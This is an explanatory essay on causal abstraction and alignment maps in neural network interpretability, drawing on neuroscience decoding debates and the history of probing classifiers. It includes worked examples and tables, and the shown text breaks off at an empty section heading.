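# Why causal abstraction becomes trivial when alignment maps are unrestricted

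## Mapping a network's states to the variables of an algorithm

Causal abstraction is a framework for testing whether a neural network carries out a particular algorithm. It belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the study of a network's internal mechanisms in relation to its behaviour (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026, *Understanding AI from the Inside*). A researcher writes down an algorithm that solves the task, locates each of its variables in the network, changes the values there, and checks whether the network's output changes as the algorithm's would. Locating them requires a map from the network's internal numbers to the algorithm's variables. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved that if this map can be any invertible function, almost any network passes the test for almost any algorithm.

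Each layer of a network takes a list of numbers, multiplies it by learned weights, usually applies a simple non-linear function, and outputs a new list. This new list is the layer's hidden state, and each entry is the activation of one neuron. A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes a hidden state at every layer for every token position. If a layer has d neurons, its hidden state is a point in d-dimensional space, and most of what follows concerns the choice of axes for that space.

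### The algorithm as a graph of variables

In this framework, an algorithm is a causal model, meaning a graph of variables with a rule for computing each one from its parents. The standard example is the hierarchical equality task. Its input is two pairs of objects, (x1, x2) and (x3, x4), and the answer is True if the objects match in both pairs or in neither. So (A, A, B, B) and (A, B, C, D) give True, while (A, B, C, C) gives False. The obvious algorithm has two inner variables, E1, which records whether x1 = x2, and E2, which records whether x3 = x4. The output is True if E1 and E2 are equal.

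Other algorithms give the same answers on every input. One computes E1 and does everything else in a single step. Another stores x1 and does all the computation in the last step. All of them are always right, so checking their outputs can't distinguish them unless someone overwrites an inner variable and lets the rest of the computation run.

### Interchange interventions

The overwriting uses two inputs, a base and a source. In the algorithm, an interchange intervention runs the base input but sets one inner variable to the value it takes on the source input. In the network, it runs the base input but replaces part of a hidden state with the values that part takes on the source input (many researchers call this activation patching). The algorithm matches the network if the two interventions give the same output for every choice of base and source.

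*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) includes a small hand-built network that illustrates this. Its inputs, x1 to x4, are each 0 or 1. The four neurons in its first hidden layer compute x1 − x2, x2 − x1, x3 − x4 and x4 − x3, with any negative result set to zero. The first two neurons sum to a, which is 0 if x1 = x2 and 1 otherwise, and the last two sum to b. The remaining layers compute |a − b| − 0.99(a + b), again with negatives set to zero, and the network's answer is True when the result is 0. The proposed match assigns the first two neurons to E1 and the last two to E2.

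Take (1, 1, 0, 1) as the base and (1, 0, 1, 1) as the source, and intervene on E1:

| Run | E1, E2 and answer in the algorithm | First hidden layer | Final number | Network's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | True, False: False | (0, 0, 0, 1) | 0.01 | False |
| Source | False, True: False | (1, 0, 0, 0) | 0.01 | False |
| Base, with E1 from the source | False, False: True | (1, 0, 0, 1) | 0 | True |

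In both the algorithm and the network, each input yields False when left alone, but the patched run yields True. The intervention therefore transferred only the fact that the source's first pair differs, not the source's answer, and the network combined that fact with the base's second pair.

Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of such interventions after which the network outputs what the algorithm predicts. Here the outputs match for all 256 pairs of base and source, so IIA is 1. Suppose instead that a researcher had assigned only the first neuron to E1. With the source (0, 1, 1, 1), that neuron is 0 in both runs, so the swap changes nothing and the network still outputs False, while the algorithm's output becomes True. Over all 256 pairs this assignment scores 0.69, but even a swap that never had any effect would score 0.5, because the source's E1 equals the base's in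 half the pairs. Trained networks rarely reach exactly 1, and Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Abstraction*, treat IIA as a measure of how closely the algorithm approximates the network.

For language models, the usual task is indirect object identification. Wang, Variengien and colleagues studied it in GPT-2 small, an early language model, in *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022). Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary". A three-step algorithm can do this: find the names, discard the one that occurs twice, and output the other. GPT-2 small gave the correct name a higher probability than the repeated one in 99.3% of 100,000 examples.

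For their own tests, Sutter and colleagues used an algorithm with one inner variable, which records the order of the names. The Mary sentence has the order ABBA (Mary, John, John, then Mary as the answer). If the first-named person does the giving, the order is ABAB. Patching the variable from an ABAB sentence into the Mary sentence should change the answer to "John", even if the ABAB sentence names two other people.

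### Why single neurons are the wrong unit

In the hand-built network, the designers gave each variable its own neurons, but a trained network may not be organized this way. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023) distinguishes two complications that people often confuse. A polysemantic neuron seems to represent several unrelated concepts. A distributed representation stores a concept along a direction in the space of hidden states, which is a weighted combination of neurons, so no single neuron corresponds to the concept. Both ideas date back to neural network research in the 1980s.

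In *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023) trained a network to perfect accuracy on hierarchical equality and looked for E1 and E2 in its first hidden layer. A brute-force search over groups of neurons reached an IIA of 0.60. After they applied a rotation found by gradient descent to the hidden state, IIA rose as high as 1.00.

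Their smallest example shows why a rotation can matter so much. The task is to answer True when two inputs p and q are both 1, and the algorithm has two inner variables that hold copies of p and q. The network has two neurons:

h1 = 0.94p − 0.34q

h2 = 0.34p + 0.94q

The numbers 0.94 and 0.34 are the cosine and sine of 20°, so the hidden state is the input rotated by 20°. The network outputs True when h1 + h2 − 1.8 is positive, which happens only for p = q = 1.

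Suppose the base is (0, 1), the source is (1, 1), and we intervene on the copy of p. In the algorithm, p becomes 1 and q stays 1, so the output is True. In the network, the base's hidden state is (−0.34, 0.94) and the source's is (0.60, 1.28). Replacing the base's first value with the source's gives (0.60, 0.94), the total is −0.26, and the output is False. This is the only one of the sixteen possible pairs that fails for this variable, but the exact relation requires every pair to match.

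If we rotate both hidden states back by 20° before swapping, the base becomes (0, 1) and the source (1, 1). Replacing the base's first coordinate with the source's gives (1, 1). Rotating that forward by 20° gives (0.60, 1.28), and the total is 0.08. The answer is True, as the algorithm requires, because the network encodes the variable along a direction 20° from the first neuron's axis.

### The alignment map

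The general version of that rotation is an alignment map, an invertible function φ that re-expresses a hidden state as an equal number of latent coordinates. The researcher assigns some of these coordinates to the algorithm's variables and may leave the rest unassigned. An interchange intervention then has three steps:

1. Apply φ to the hidden states of the base and the source.
2. Copy the coordinates assigned to the chosen variable from the source into the base.
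3. Apply the inverse of φ and let the network continue from the result.

Invertibility keeps the map honest in one respect. If nobody copies anything in step 2, step 3 returns the original hidden state exactly, so the map by itself cannot alter the network's behaviour. It can only alter what counts as "part" of a hidden state when someone replaces a part. (Whole-state patching, which replaces the entire hidden state at a site, needs no map at all.)

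Under constructive abstraction, which Sander Beckers and Joseph Halpern defined in 2019, each variable of the algorithm has its own group of neurons, no two groups overlap, and interventions on the groups match interventions on the variables. Distributed abstraction applies the same conditions to latent coordinates, which an alignment map computes from the neurons. In practice researchers test a weaker, "input-restricted" form, in which they overwrite a variable only with values produced by some actual input or by other such interventions. The 2025 theorem is about this weaker form.

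### Three families of map

The map φ must be invertible and meet the matching condition, but it can otherwise be any function. *Parasite Features*, by Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026), defines abstraction relative to a chosen family of maps, which makes the dependence on the allowed maps explicit. Each family reflects an assumption about how networks store information.

The most restrictive alignment map is the identity map, which leaves the neurons as they are, so the only choice is which neurons to assign to which variable. If an assignment works, the algorithm is a constructive abstraction of the network. Expecting one to work means assuming that neurons are the network's natural units, an idea known as the privileged bases hypothesis.

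Linear maps multiply the hidden state by an invertible matrix. Most work uses rotations or orthogonal matrices, which include reflections as well. These preserve lengths and angles, so the subspaces assigned to different variables stay at right angles. A general invertible matrix can also stretch and shear the space. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026), a study of how the language model Llama adds, still uses orthogonal matrices and reports interchange intervention accuracy (IIA).

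The assumption behind this family is the linear representation hypothesis, the claim that networks encode concepts in directions or linear subspaces of their hidden states. Much of its appeal comes from a 2013 finding that, in the vectors language models assign to words, "king" minus "queen" roughly equals "man" minus "woman", as if gender were a fixed offset. In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) separate a strong version, on which all the features a network uses are linear directions, from a weak version, on which some are. A single counterexample refutes the strong version, but the weak version is very hard to refute, and Lee and colleagues doubt that it should be called a hypothesis unless it specifies a model, a layer, a feature and a dataset. They also found that a substantial share of the literature assumes the hypothesis to justify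 linear tools, so it supports the linear family less than its popularity suggests.

The widest family of alignment maps contains every invertible function. Using it requires only the assumption that the hidden state contains the information in some form. In *Causal Abstraction*, Geiger and colleagues reasonably worry that building linearity into the theory would rule out real structure. They would rather treat each proposed way of dividing up a network as a hypothesis that experiments can refute.

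But a free choice of mapping can give strange results, as a circuit in Geiger, Harding and Icard's essay on computational explanation shows. The circuit solves hierarchical equality with two inner variables. D1 records whether x1 = x2. D2 is the final answer, computed from all four inputs in one step, and the output copies D2. Nothing else in the circuit depends on D1, so swapping its value doesn't change the output, and no variable records whether x3 = x4.

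An alignment map can keep D1 and replace D2 with a new coordinate that records whether D1 and D2 agree. Since D2 records whether the two equalities agree, the new coordinate always equals E2. The map is invertible on the circuit's binary values. Swapping D1 in the new coordinates and mapping back also changes D2, because D2 must take the value that keeps the second coordinate fixed. With the base and source from the earlier table, the output goes from False to True, as in the algorithm. The circuit's output matches the algorithm's for every other pair too, so IIA is 1 even though E1 has no effect on the circuit's output and E2 does not appear in the circuit.

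This circuit passes the same test as a network built to compute its answer by comparing two equalities, yet it is hard to believe that the circuit works that way. We therefore need to ask which maps should count as evidence that a network implements an algorithm, and whether there is a better reason than convenience for restricting them.

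## Neuroscience's linear test for explicit representation

Philosophers faced a version of this problem before causal abstraction existed. A system can contain information without representing it explicitly. Kirsh (1990), in *When is Information Explicitly Represented?*, argued that ordinary intuitions about this distinction are inconsistent and proposed that information is explicit if the system can extract it in constant time. He later made explicitness a matter of degree, measured by how much computation the system needs. The numeral "5" and the expression "the fifth root of 3125" refer to the same number, but most people have to calculate before they can use the second. Someone who has memorized the powers of 5 only has to recall it. Explicitness therefore depends on the system's resources as well as on the format. *Explicitness with psychological ground* (1998) also treats explicitness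 as continuous, but still places a requirement on the structure of the representation itself.

The question arose in neuroscience when researchers began to train decoders, which are statistical models that predict something about a stimulus, such as which object an animal is looking at, from recorded brain activity. If the decoder can be any function, its success shows only that the activity contains the information in some form. This is a very weak finding in vision, because everything the brain learns from a glimpse enters through the retina, and later processing can lose information about the image but can't add any. With enough data, an unrestricted decoder could identify a face from retinal activity at least as well as from activity in any later area.

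### Untangling

Later visual areas can change the format of the retina's information. *Untangling invariant object recognition* (DiCarlo and Cox, 2007) describes this change geometrically. About a million retinal ganglion cells carry the eye's signals to the brain. If each cell's firing rate is one axis, a glimpse of a face is a point in a space of a million dimensions. As the face turns, moves or changes size, the point travels over a curved surface called the object's manifold. The manifolds of two faces don't cross, but in the retina they are tangled like two sheets of paper crumpled together, and no flat boundary separates them. DiCarlo and Cox concluded that the retina's information about objects is usually sufficient but "badly formatted".

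To illustrate untangling, suppose one brain area has two neurons. Plotted against each other, their firing rates trace a quarter-circle of radius 1 as Joe turns his head from left to right, and a quarter-circle of radius 1.2 as Sam does the same. A second area squares each rate.

| Pose | Joe, first area | Sam, first area | Joe, second area | Sam, second area |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | (1, 0) | (1.2, 0) | (1, 0) | (1.44, 0) |
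| Middle | (0.71, 0.71) | (0.85, 0.85) | (0.5, 0.5) | (0.72, 0.72) |
| Right | (0, 1) | (0, 1.2) | (0, 1) | (0, 1.44) |

In the first area, no straight line separates Joe's points from Sam's. If one did, the point halfway between Sam's left and right poses, (0.6, 0.6), would be on Sam's side. But (0.6, 0.6) also lies between Joe's middle pose and the point halfway between his left and right poses, so it would have to be on Joe's side too.

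In the second area, the rates add up to 1 for every pose of Joe and to 1.44 for every pose of Sam. A neuron that sums these rates and fires when the total exceeds 1.2 therefore detects Sam. Squaring is invertible here because firing rates are never negative, so the two areas contain the same information. An unrestricted decoder would do equally well on both areas, while a linear decoder succeeds only on the second.

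The arcs have also become straight segments, and the position along a segment still gives the pose. DiCarlo and Cox thought the brain does something similar. They argued that a population of neurons can separate objects without containing the textbook ideal, a neuron that responds to one object regardless of its position and size. They considered a population without such neurons better because it keeps the information about pose, position and size.

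### Decoding objects from inferior temporal cortex

*Fast Readout of Object Identity from Macaque Inferior Temporal Cortex* (Hung, Kreiman and colleagues, 2005) provided the main evidence that the brain untangles objects. Inferior temporal (IT) cortex is the last stage of the cortical pathway for object recognition, which begins with the primary visual area, V1. The team recorded from more than 300 IT sites in two monkeys while the animals passively viewed 77 greyscale objects from eight categories, including human faces, foods and vehicles.

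For each site, the researchers counted spikes in 50-millisecond bins between 100 and 300 milliseconds after the picture appeared. They trained one linear classifier per category, which computes a weighted sum of the counts, and took the category with the highest output as the answer. They did the same for the 77 individual objects. Using 256 randomly chosen sites, the classifiers picked the right category on 94% of held-out presentations (chance was 12.5%) and the right object on 72% (chance was 1.3%). A single 12.5-millisecond bin, in which a site typically fired between zero and two spikes, was enough for 70% accuracy on categories.

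High accuracy on the same pictures wouldn't show much untangling, since even V1 responds differently to different pictures. In a more telling test with 71 additional sites, Hung and colleagues trained the classifiers on objects at one size and position and tested them at others. Performance fell by less than 10%. Categorization became substantially worse when they replaced the eight categories with random groups of objects, so the classifiers weren't flexible enough to learn any grouping equally well.

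Non-linear classifiers did no better than linear ones once there were more than 64 sites. DiCarlo and Cox added that the same classifiers fail on a simulated V1 population of equal size, and concluded that the success came from the format in IT, not the classifier. That seems right, though real V1 recordings would have been a stronger comparison. Hung and colleagues also recorded the sites one after another and combined them as if they were independent, which leaves out any correlations between neurons that fire together.

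### From usable to used

DiCarlo and Cox had a biological reason for making the standard a linear decoder rather than, say, a quadratic one. To a first approximation, a neuron works like a linear classifier: it adds up its inputs, weighted by the strength of its synapses, and fires if the total passes a threshold. So if a linear classifier can extract a piece of information, one downstream neuron could extract it in one step, whereas tangled information needs more processing first. This is close to Kirsh's criterion, with a single neuron's operation as the unit of computation. It is a better reason than simplicity because it specifies what is supposed to use the information and how.

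Many neuroscientists went further and treated linear decodability as the definition of explicit representation. Ritchie, Kaplan and Klein (2017), in *Decoding the Brain*, trace this step through the literature and reject it. They argue against what they call the decoder's dictum, which holds that if researchers can decode information from a pattern of activity, they have strong evidence that the pattern represents it. On their account, a state represents something only if it carries information about that thing and plays a role in the system because of that information. Decoding is direct evidence only that the state carries the information.

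Defenders of the dictum agreed that non-linear decoders are too powerful, since they can extract information that the brain could not use. Ritchie and colleagues reply that linear decoders have the same fault. A linear classifier can use any weights that separate the experimenter's categories, whether or not the brain uses those weights. A neuron could implement the classifier, but that doesn't show that any neuron does.

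Their best example is V1, an area that neuroscientists understand well. Its neurons encode the orientation of edges, and neurons with similar preferences form columns about 2 millimetres across in humans. Functional MRI (fMRI), which measures blood oxygen, averages over blocks of tissue more than 2 millimetres wide, so it should blur the columns. Linear classifiers can decode orientation from fMRI anyway. They may be using slightly uneven sampling of the columns, a large-scale bias in V1's map of the visual field, or responses to the edges of the stimulus. V1 does represent orientation, so the dictum's conclusion is correct here, but the decoding may not depend on the orientation columns.

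The dictum gives a misleading answer for motion. Most neurons in area MT encode the direction of motion, compared with fewer than half in V1, yet one fMRI study decoded motion with 86% accuracy from V1 and only 65% from MT. Failures to decode can also mislead. In one part of the macaque brain, single neurons strongly encode the identity of faces, but a classifier could not recover identity from fMRI of the same region.

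All three cases involve fMRI, and no neuron receives an fMRI signal as input, so the argument from what a single neuron can do doesn't apply to them. It applies better to the spikes that Hung and colleagues recorded, but even they wrote that their results don't imply that the brain uses the same coding schemes or algorithms as their classifiers.

A linear decoder is also only a loose approximation of a downstream neuron. In *Beyond linear regression*, Ivanova, Schrimpf and colleagues (2022) point out that real readout is probably both sparse and non-linear. If it is sparse, each downstream neuron receives input from only some of the recorded cells, so a decoder can compute many weighted sums that no neuron can. If it is non-linear, a neuron may extract some things in one step that a linear decoder misses. Some decoders also use signals from the whole brain, which no downstream area could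 receive in full.

One response is to check whether decoding predicts behaviour. In an fMRI study of people judging shapes, researchers could decode a shape's category from both early visual cortex and the lateral occipital complex, a later area. They found only in the later area that they could decode the category on correct trials but not on incorrect ones, which suggests that people relied on the information there. Ritchie and colleagues count this as evidence but don't think it is enough, because an area can carry information that only correlates with whatever the brain uses.

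They would rather start from a psychological model of how people use the activity and derive predictions from it. For instance, if people categorize objects by which side of a boundary the activity falls on, they should respond faster when it falls farther from the boundary. Two studies found this pattern. This test is harder to pass than accuracy because the distances have to be right as well as the labels. But it involves no intervention, so an area would pass even if it mirrored the relevant distances without contributing to the response. Ritchie and colleagues say that such results show how to make progress but don't settle what the brain represents. To show that the brain uses a piece of information, an experimenter would have to change it and see whether behaviour changes, as interchange interventions do in artificial networks.

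### Two complaints about linear maps

Researchers also use linear maps to compare brains with models of the brain. They fit a linear regression from an artificial network's activations to recorded neural responses, and treat a good fit as evidence that the network resembles the brain. The biological argument does not justify this use of linear maps. Ivanova and colleagues note that it applies only to maps from a brain area to whatever uses its output, whereas the regression runs from a model to the brain and no neuron performs it.

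Ivanova and colleagues think neuroscientists rely on linear maps too much, because few of the reasons for fitting a map require it to be linear. A researcher who wants to know whether a brain area contains any information about a feature, or to simulate the area as accurately as possible, has no theoretical reason to restrict the map. Interpreting individual weights does require a linear map, along with features that have names. Comparing an early and a late layer of a network as models of a brain area requires some restriction, because a powerful map could compute the late layer's features from the early layer's and erase the difference between them.

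They propose replacing the choice between linear and non-linear with a measure of complexity, such as the number of free parameters, the length of the shortest description of the map, or the number of examples needed to fit it. A sparse linear map would then count as simpler than a dense one, and a non-linear map with a known biological basis could count as fairly simple. This improves on a yes-or-no rule, but each measure has a weakness. Description length depends on the language used to describe the map, and two maps with the same number of parameters can differ greatly in expressive power. With any of these measures, researchers would still have to decide how much complexity to allow.

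The opposite complaint is that linear maps are too permissive. If a linear regression can make many different networks fit the same brain data, a good fit is weak evidence about which network works like the brain. The 2024 position paper *Maximizing Neural Regression Scores May Not Identify Good Models of the Brain* argues that by selecting networks for their regression scores, the field has mostly rediscovered general properties of regression. Some researchers have moved to stricter maps, such as soft matching, which pairs individual neurons with individual units even when the two populations differ in size.

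Thobani, Sagastuy-Brena and colleagues (2025) took up this worry in *Model-brain comparison using inter-animal transforms* and proposed an empirical way to choose the family of maps. Brains differ between animals of the same species, so a fair comparison has to allow for those differences. On their definition, the right family is the strictest one that predicts one animal's responses from another's as accurately as possible. A model should then have to match an animal through the same family, in both directions.

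They first tested the idea on artificial "animals", which were copies of a network model of mouse visual cortex that they trained from different random starting points. A good map should predict a layer's responses in one copy from the same layer in another. It should also be specific, meaning it should not make different layers look alike. For each layer in each copy, they took the average dissimilarity a to the same layer in other copies and the average dissimilarity b to other layers, and computed (b − a) / max(a, b). A score near 1 means that the map separates the layers well.

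Linear regression predicted the middle layers only moderately well because of the activation function, the simple non-linear step at the end of each layer. The copies were close to linear transformations of each other before this step but not after it, so Thobani and colleagues built a map that undoes the activation function, applies a fitted linear map, and then reapplies the function. This map beat linear regression on both prediction and specificity, while soft matching did worse than regression on both. A seven-layer network, the most flexible map they tried, predicted about as well as the new map but distinguished the layers less well, though still slightly better than linear regression did.

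These results fit neither complaint neatly. If linear maps' only problem were permissiveness, soft matching should have been more specific than they were and the seven-layer network less specific, but the opposite happened in both cases. Making maps more flexible without limit didn't help either. The best map belongs to a different family, rather than being a stricter or looser version of a linear map. It contains a fitted linear map of the same size, so counting parameters would barely distinguish the two. Knowing how the networks compute made the difference. In the simulation, Thobani and colleagues could undo the exact activation function because they had chosen it. For real neurons they have to approximate it, and in the simulation the approximate version still improved on linear regression, but by less.

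## How powerful a probe may be, 2018 to 2022

Researchers who study language models ran into the neuroscientists' problem when they began to train decoders, which they call probes, on hidden states. A probe is a small model that learns to predict a property of the input, such as a word's part of speech, from the hidden state a network computes for that word. The network stays fixed, and nobody intervenes on it. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, traces the method back to about 2015 and notes that researchers have taken a high score to mean anything from the information being present in the hidden state to the network using it.

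Most of the debate concerned ELMo and BERT, two early language models that are tiny by present standards. Their scores are now only of historical interest, but the arguments about probes apply to any network.

A probe is itself a learner, so if a hidden state preserves the whole input, a powerful enough probe with enough training data can learn any task from it. High accuracy may therefore reflect what the probe has learned rather than what the network has. Zhang and Bowman found early evidence of this problem in 2018, when their probes identified parts of speech almost as accurately from an untrained network as from a trained one. The untrained network had learned no grammar, so most of the probes' accuracy must have come from something else.

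### Control tasks and selectivity

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed measuring how much a probe can learn by itself. They compared probes to craftspeople, whose results depend on their skill as well as their materials. To test the skill, they gave each probe a second task with arbitrary labels, which they called a control task. For parts of speech, it works like this:

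1. For each distinct word in the vocabulary, draw one of the 45 part-of-speech tags at random, with common tags more likely to come up.
2. Give that tag to every occurrence of the word, whatever the context. "Dog" might count as a preposition in every sentence.
3. Train the same kind of probe on the same hidden states to predict these tags, and test it on new sentences.

One word's tag gives no clue to another's, so the probe has to recognize each word and memorize its tag. It can do no better than chance on words that were missing from its training data. Selectivity is the difference between the two scores:

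selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

Hewitt and Liang trained probes on ELMo's first layer, using about 40,000 English sentences. Their linear probes worked like the linear classifiers that Hung and colleagues used on neurons, while their multilayer probes first passed the hidden state through one or two added non-linear layers. They also tried probes with much less capacity, limiting linear probes to ten directions of the hidden state and multilayer probes to ten units per layer instead of 1,000.

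| Probe | Real accuracy (%) | Control accuracy (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Two hidden layers, 1,000 units | 97.3 | 93.2 | 4.2 |
| Linear, ten directions | 97.0 | 64.0 | 33.0 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |
| Two hidden layers, 10 units | 97.2 | 81.7 | 15.4 |

Adding a hidden layer of 1,000 units raised accuracy by 0.1 points on the real task and 21.6 points on the control task, so the extra capacity mainly helped the probe memorize. Even the linear probe memorized a good deal. Shrinking the probes barely lowered accuracy on the real task, which suggests that the usual sizes were far too large. Dropout, which randomly switches off units during training and was the most popular way of restraining probes, did not reliably help.

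The result was less clear on a harder task, in which the probe had to find the word on which each word depends grammatically, as an adjective depends on its noun. The control task assigned each word one of three arbitrary rules, which attached it to itself, to the first word of the sentence, or to the last. A bilinear probe, the counterpart of a linear probe for pairs of words, scored 89.0% with a selectivity of 6.6. A probe with two hidden layers scored 93.9% with a selectivity of only 1.9. Hewitt and Liang concluded that ELMo probably encodes some syntax in a form that the bilinear probe can't extract, and that researchers might sometimes prefer the less selective probe. Selectivity can help detect memorization, but it doesn't determine how much accuracy to give up to avoid it.

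### Which layer represents parts of speech?

Selectivity can reverse a comparison between layers. Several studies had found that probes identify parts of speech more accurately from ELMo's first layer than from its second. Hewitt and Liang's linear probe also did better on the first layer, with 97.2% accuracy compared with 96.6% on the second. The probe reached 96.3% on the output of an untrained network on top of ELMo's word vectors, so the second layer seemed to have gained almost nothing from training.

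But selectivity was 31.4 on the second layer, 26.0 on the first and 20.6 on the untrained network. Hewitt and Liang offered a plausible alternative hypothesis. A word's identity is a strong clue to its part of speech, and a probe can recognize words more easily in the first layer, which is closer to the input. The first layer's small lead in accuracy may therefore come from word recognition, while the second layer may represent grammar better. With the bilinear probe for grammatical dependencies, however, selectivity was slightly lower on the second layer than on the first.

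One problem with this method is that control accuracy depends on the hidden states as well as on the probe's capacity. Subtracting the selectivities from the accuracies gives control accuracies of 65.2%, 71.2% and 75.7% for the same kind of linear probe on three sets of hidden states. If the control task measured only the probe's capacity, these would be equal. They differ because the arbitrary tags depend on word identity, which is easier to recover from some hidden states than from others.

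*Probing via Prompting* (2022) raises a related objection. Its probe prompts the language model to do the task instead of training a separate classifier. The probe scored 74.48% on a control version of part-of-speech tagging, 19.80 points below its score on the real task. That gap would make it the least selective probe in the comparison, although the paper's other experiments pointed the opposite way. The paper traces the contradiction to the assumption that hidden states can't encode the answers to a control task because those answers are random.

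### The data-processing argument

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, rejected the premise that probes should be weak. If the aim is to find out how much information a hidden state contains about a property, they argued, the natural measure is mutual information:

I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R)

Here T is the property, such as a part of speech, and R is the hidden state. H(T) is the uncertainty about T, in bits, given only how common each tag is, and H(T | R) is the uncertainty that remains given R as well. Nobody can compute H(T | R) directly, but a probe can estimate it. The probe's average loss in bits equals H(T | R) plus an error that is never negative. Every probe therefore underestimates the information R carries about T (apart from sampling noise), and the best probe underestimates it least. On this view, researchers should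 choose the best-performing probe, however complex it is.

The next step in the argument undermines probing altogether. No function of R can contain more information about T than R does, by a standard theorem called the data-processing inequality. Let S be the sentence and BERT(S) the hidden states that BERT computes from it.

1. BERT(S) is a function of S, so I(T; S) ≥ I(T; BERT(S)).
2. Suppose that no two sentences produce the same hidden states. Then some function recovers S from BERT(S), so I(T; BERT(S)) ≥ I(T; S).
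3. The two quantities are therefore equal.

The assumption in step 2 is mild. There are only countably many sentences and uncountably many points in the space of hidden states, so two sentences are extremely unlikely to share exactly the same hidden state, if we ignore the finite precision of computer arithmetic. This is the same argument as for the retina, and it does not depend on training. A network with random weights would normally satisfy the assumption too, and its hidden states would then contain exactly as much information about grammar as BERT's.

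Pimentel and colleagues also defended memorization, arguing that people have to memorize words to learn a language, so it's unclear why a probe should lose credit for doing the same. The ideal solution to a control task is a lookup table that stores each word's tag and guesses the most common tag for unknown words. Maximizing selectivity therefore favours probes that are bad at memorizing words.

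Pimentel and colleagues also disagreed with Hewitt and Liang about the probes' mistakes. The multilayer probe often mistook singular names ending in "s", such as "Systems" in a company's name, for plurals. Hewitt and Liang suspected that it was combining clues in ways that misrepresented ELMo. Pimentel and colleagues replied that the more powerful probe made fewer mistakes overall, so a researcher worried about misreading the network should want an even better one.

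### What probing would then be for

Taken at face value, the theorem means that a perfect probe would measure only how far the sentence determines a word's part of speech. This is a property of language, and the result would be the same for every network that keeps its inputs distinct, so the probe would reveal nothing about the network.

Pimentel and colleagues' experiments showed that real probes aren't perfect. In eleven languages, they compared BERT with fastText, which gives each word the same vector in every context. In English, the uncertainty about a word's part of speech was 3.61 bits. The best probe reduced it to 0.23 bits using BERT and 0.39 using fastText. The difference of 0.16 bits, or 4.4% of the original uncertainty, is BERT's estimated gain from context.

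The estimated gain was positive in only five of the eleven languages, and in Turkish it was −4.2%. The true gain cannot be negative, because a probe could in principle identify the word from BERT's hidden state and then look up its fastText vector. The probes did not learn to do this from the available data, so the method measured how easily a probe can extract information, which it was designed to exclude.

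Pimentel and colleagues accepted that many researchers had really wanted to measure ease of extraction, which I(T; R) leaves out entirely. They urged the field to define it rigorously but didn't attempt this themselves. The need for such a definition seems the right lesson to draw from the theorem. A limit on the probe is then part of the definition of what researchers are measuring, and a score means little until they specify the limit. Linear and two-layer probes measure different properties of the same hidden state, and neither is a faulty version of an unrestricted probe. Researchers still have to justify the limit they choose, and later work on usable information and the architectural bottleneck principle tried to do this by considering what an observer, or the network itself, can compute.

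### Description length

Another approach is to allow probes of any complexity but penalize that complexity, rather than fix a limit in advance. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (Voita and Titov, 2020) does this by treating probing as sending a message. Alice has hidden states and their labels, while Bob has only the hidden states. Alice wants to send Bob the labels in as few bits as possible. A probe helps because a label to which it gives probability p can be sent in −log₂ p bits. But Bob also needs the probe, so the total number of bits must include those that describe the probe as well as those that encode the labels.

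An online code accounts for the probe's complexity without sending the probe itself. Alice and Bob agree beforehand on a type of probe and a training procedure. Alice sends the first block of labels without using a probe. She and Bob then each train the same probe on that block, and Alice uses it to encode the next one. They retrain on all the labels sent so far and repeat the process until every block has been sent.

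Suppose there are 16 labels of four kinds. Without a probe, each label has probability 0.25 and costs 2 bits, so the full list costs 32. Suppose too that the probe learns real parts of speech quickly and arbitrary tags slowly, and gives the same probability to the correct label throughout a block:

| Labels sent | Labels used for training | Real tags: probability | Real tags: bits | Arbitrary tags: probability | Arbitrary tags: bits |
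|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 4 | 0 | 0.25 | 8 | 0.25 | 8 |
| 5 to 8 | 4 | 0.5 | 4 | 0.25 | 8 |
| 9 to 16 | 8 | 0.9 | 1.2 | 0.5 | 8 |
| Total | | | 13.2 | | 24 |

After training on all 16 labels, the probe might be equally accurate on both tasks. The code lengths still differ by almost 11 bits because the real tags follow a pattern the probe can learn from a few examples.

Voita and Titov also used a variational code, in which Alice sends the probe's weights explicitly. Weights that don't need to be precise cost less, and training removes neurons that aren't worth their price. The two codes gave similar results. On Hewitt and Liang's data, with a large two-layer probe, the online code gave these lengths:

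| ELMo layer | Real accuracy (%) | Control accuracy (%) | Real code (kilobits) | Control code (kilobits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input | 93.7 | 96.3 | 173 | 302 |
| First | 97.5 | 91.9 | 96 | 515 |
| Second | 97.3 | 89.4 | 115 | 717 |

At the input layer, where each word has a fixed vector, the probe was more accurate on arbitrary tags than on real ones, but the code for the arbitrary tags was much longer. The variational code showed that the extra length came from the probe, which began with two hidden layers of 1,000 neurons and kept 33 and 49 of them for the real tags, but 214 and 137 for the arbitrary ones. When Voita and Titov varied the probe's size, it was more accurate on the arbitrary tags at this layer in eight of ten settings, but the code was shorter for the real tags in all ten.

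Description length also separates trained networks from untrained ones, which mutual information can't do. In another part-of-speech experiment, Voita and Titov replaced ELMo's weights above the input layer with random ones. Probe accuracy on the first layer fell only from 97.8% to 95.7%, while the online code grew from 192 to 294 kilobits.

Description length doesn't settle which of ELMo's layers better represents parts of speech. It favors the first layer, where the code for the real tags is shorter, but selectivity, calculated from the same table, favors the second (7.9 against 5.6). Anything that makes the real tags easier to learn shortens their code, including easy recognition of words, while selectivity subtracts some of that advantage. Dividing the length of the control code by that of the real code also puts the second layer ahead. The answer therefore depends on whether knowing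 a word's identity should count towards representing its part of speech, which no measure of complexity can decide.

### Accuracy against complexity

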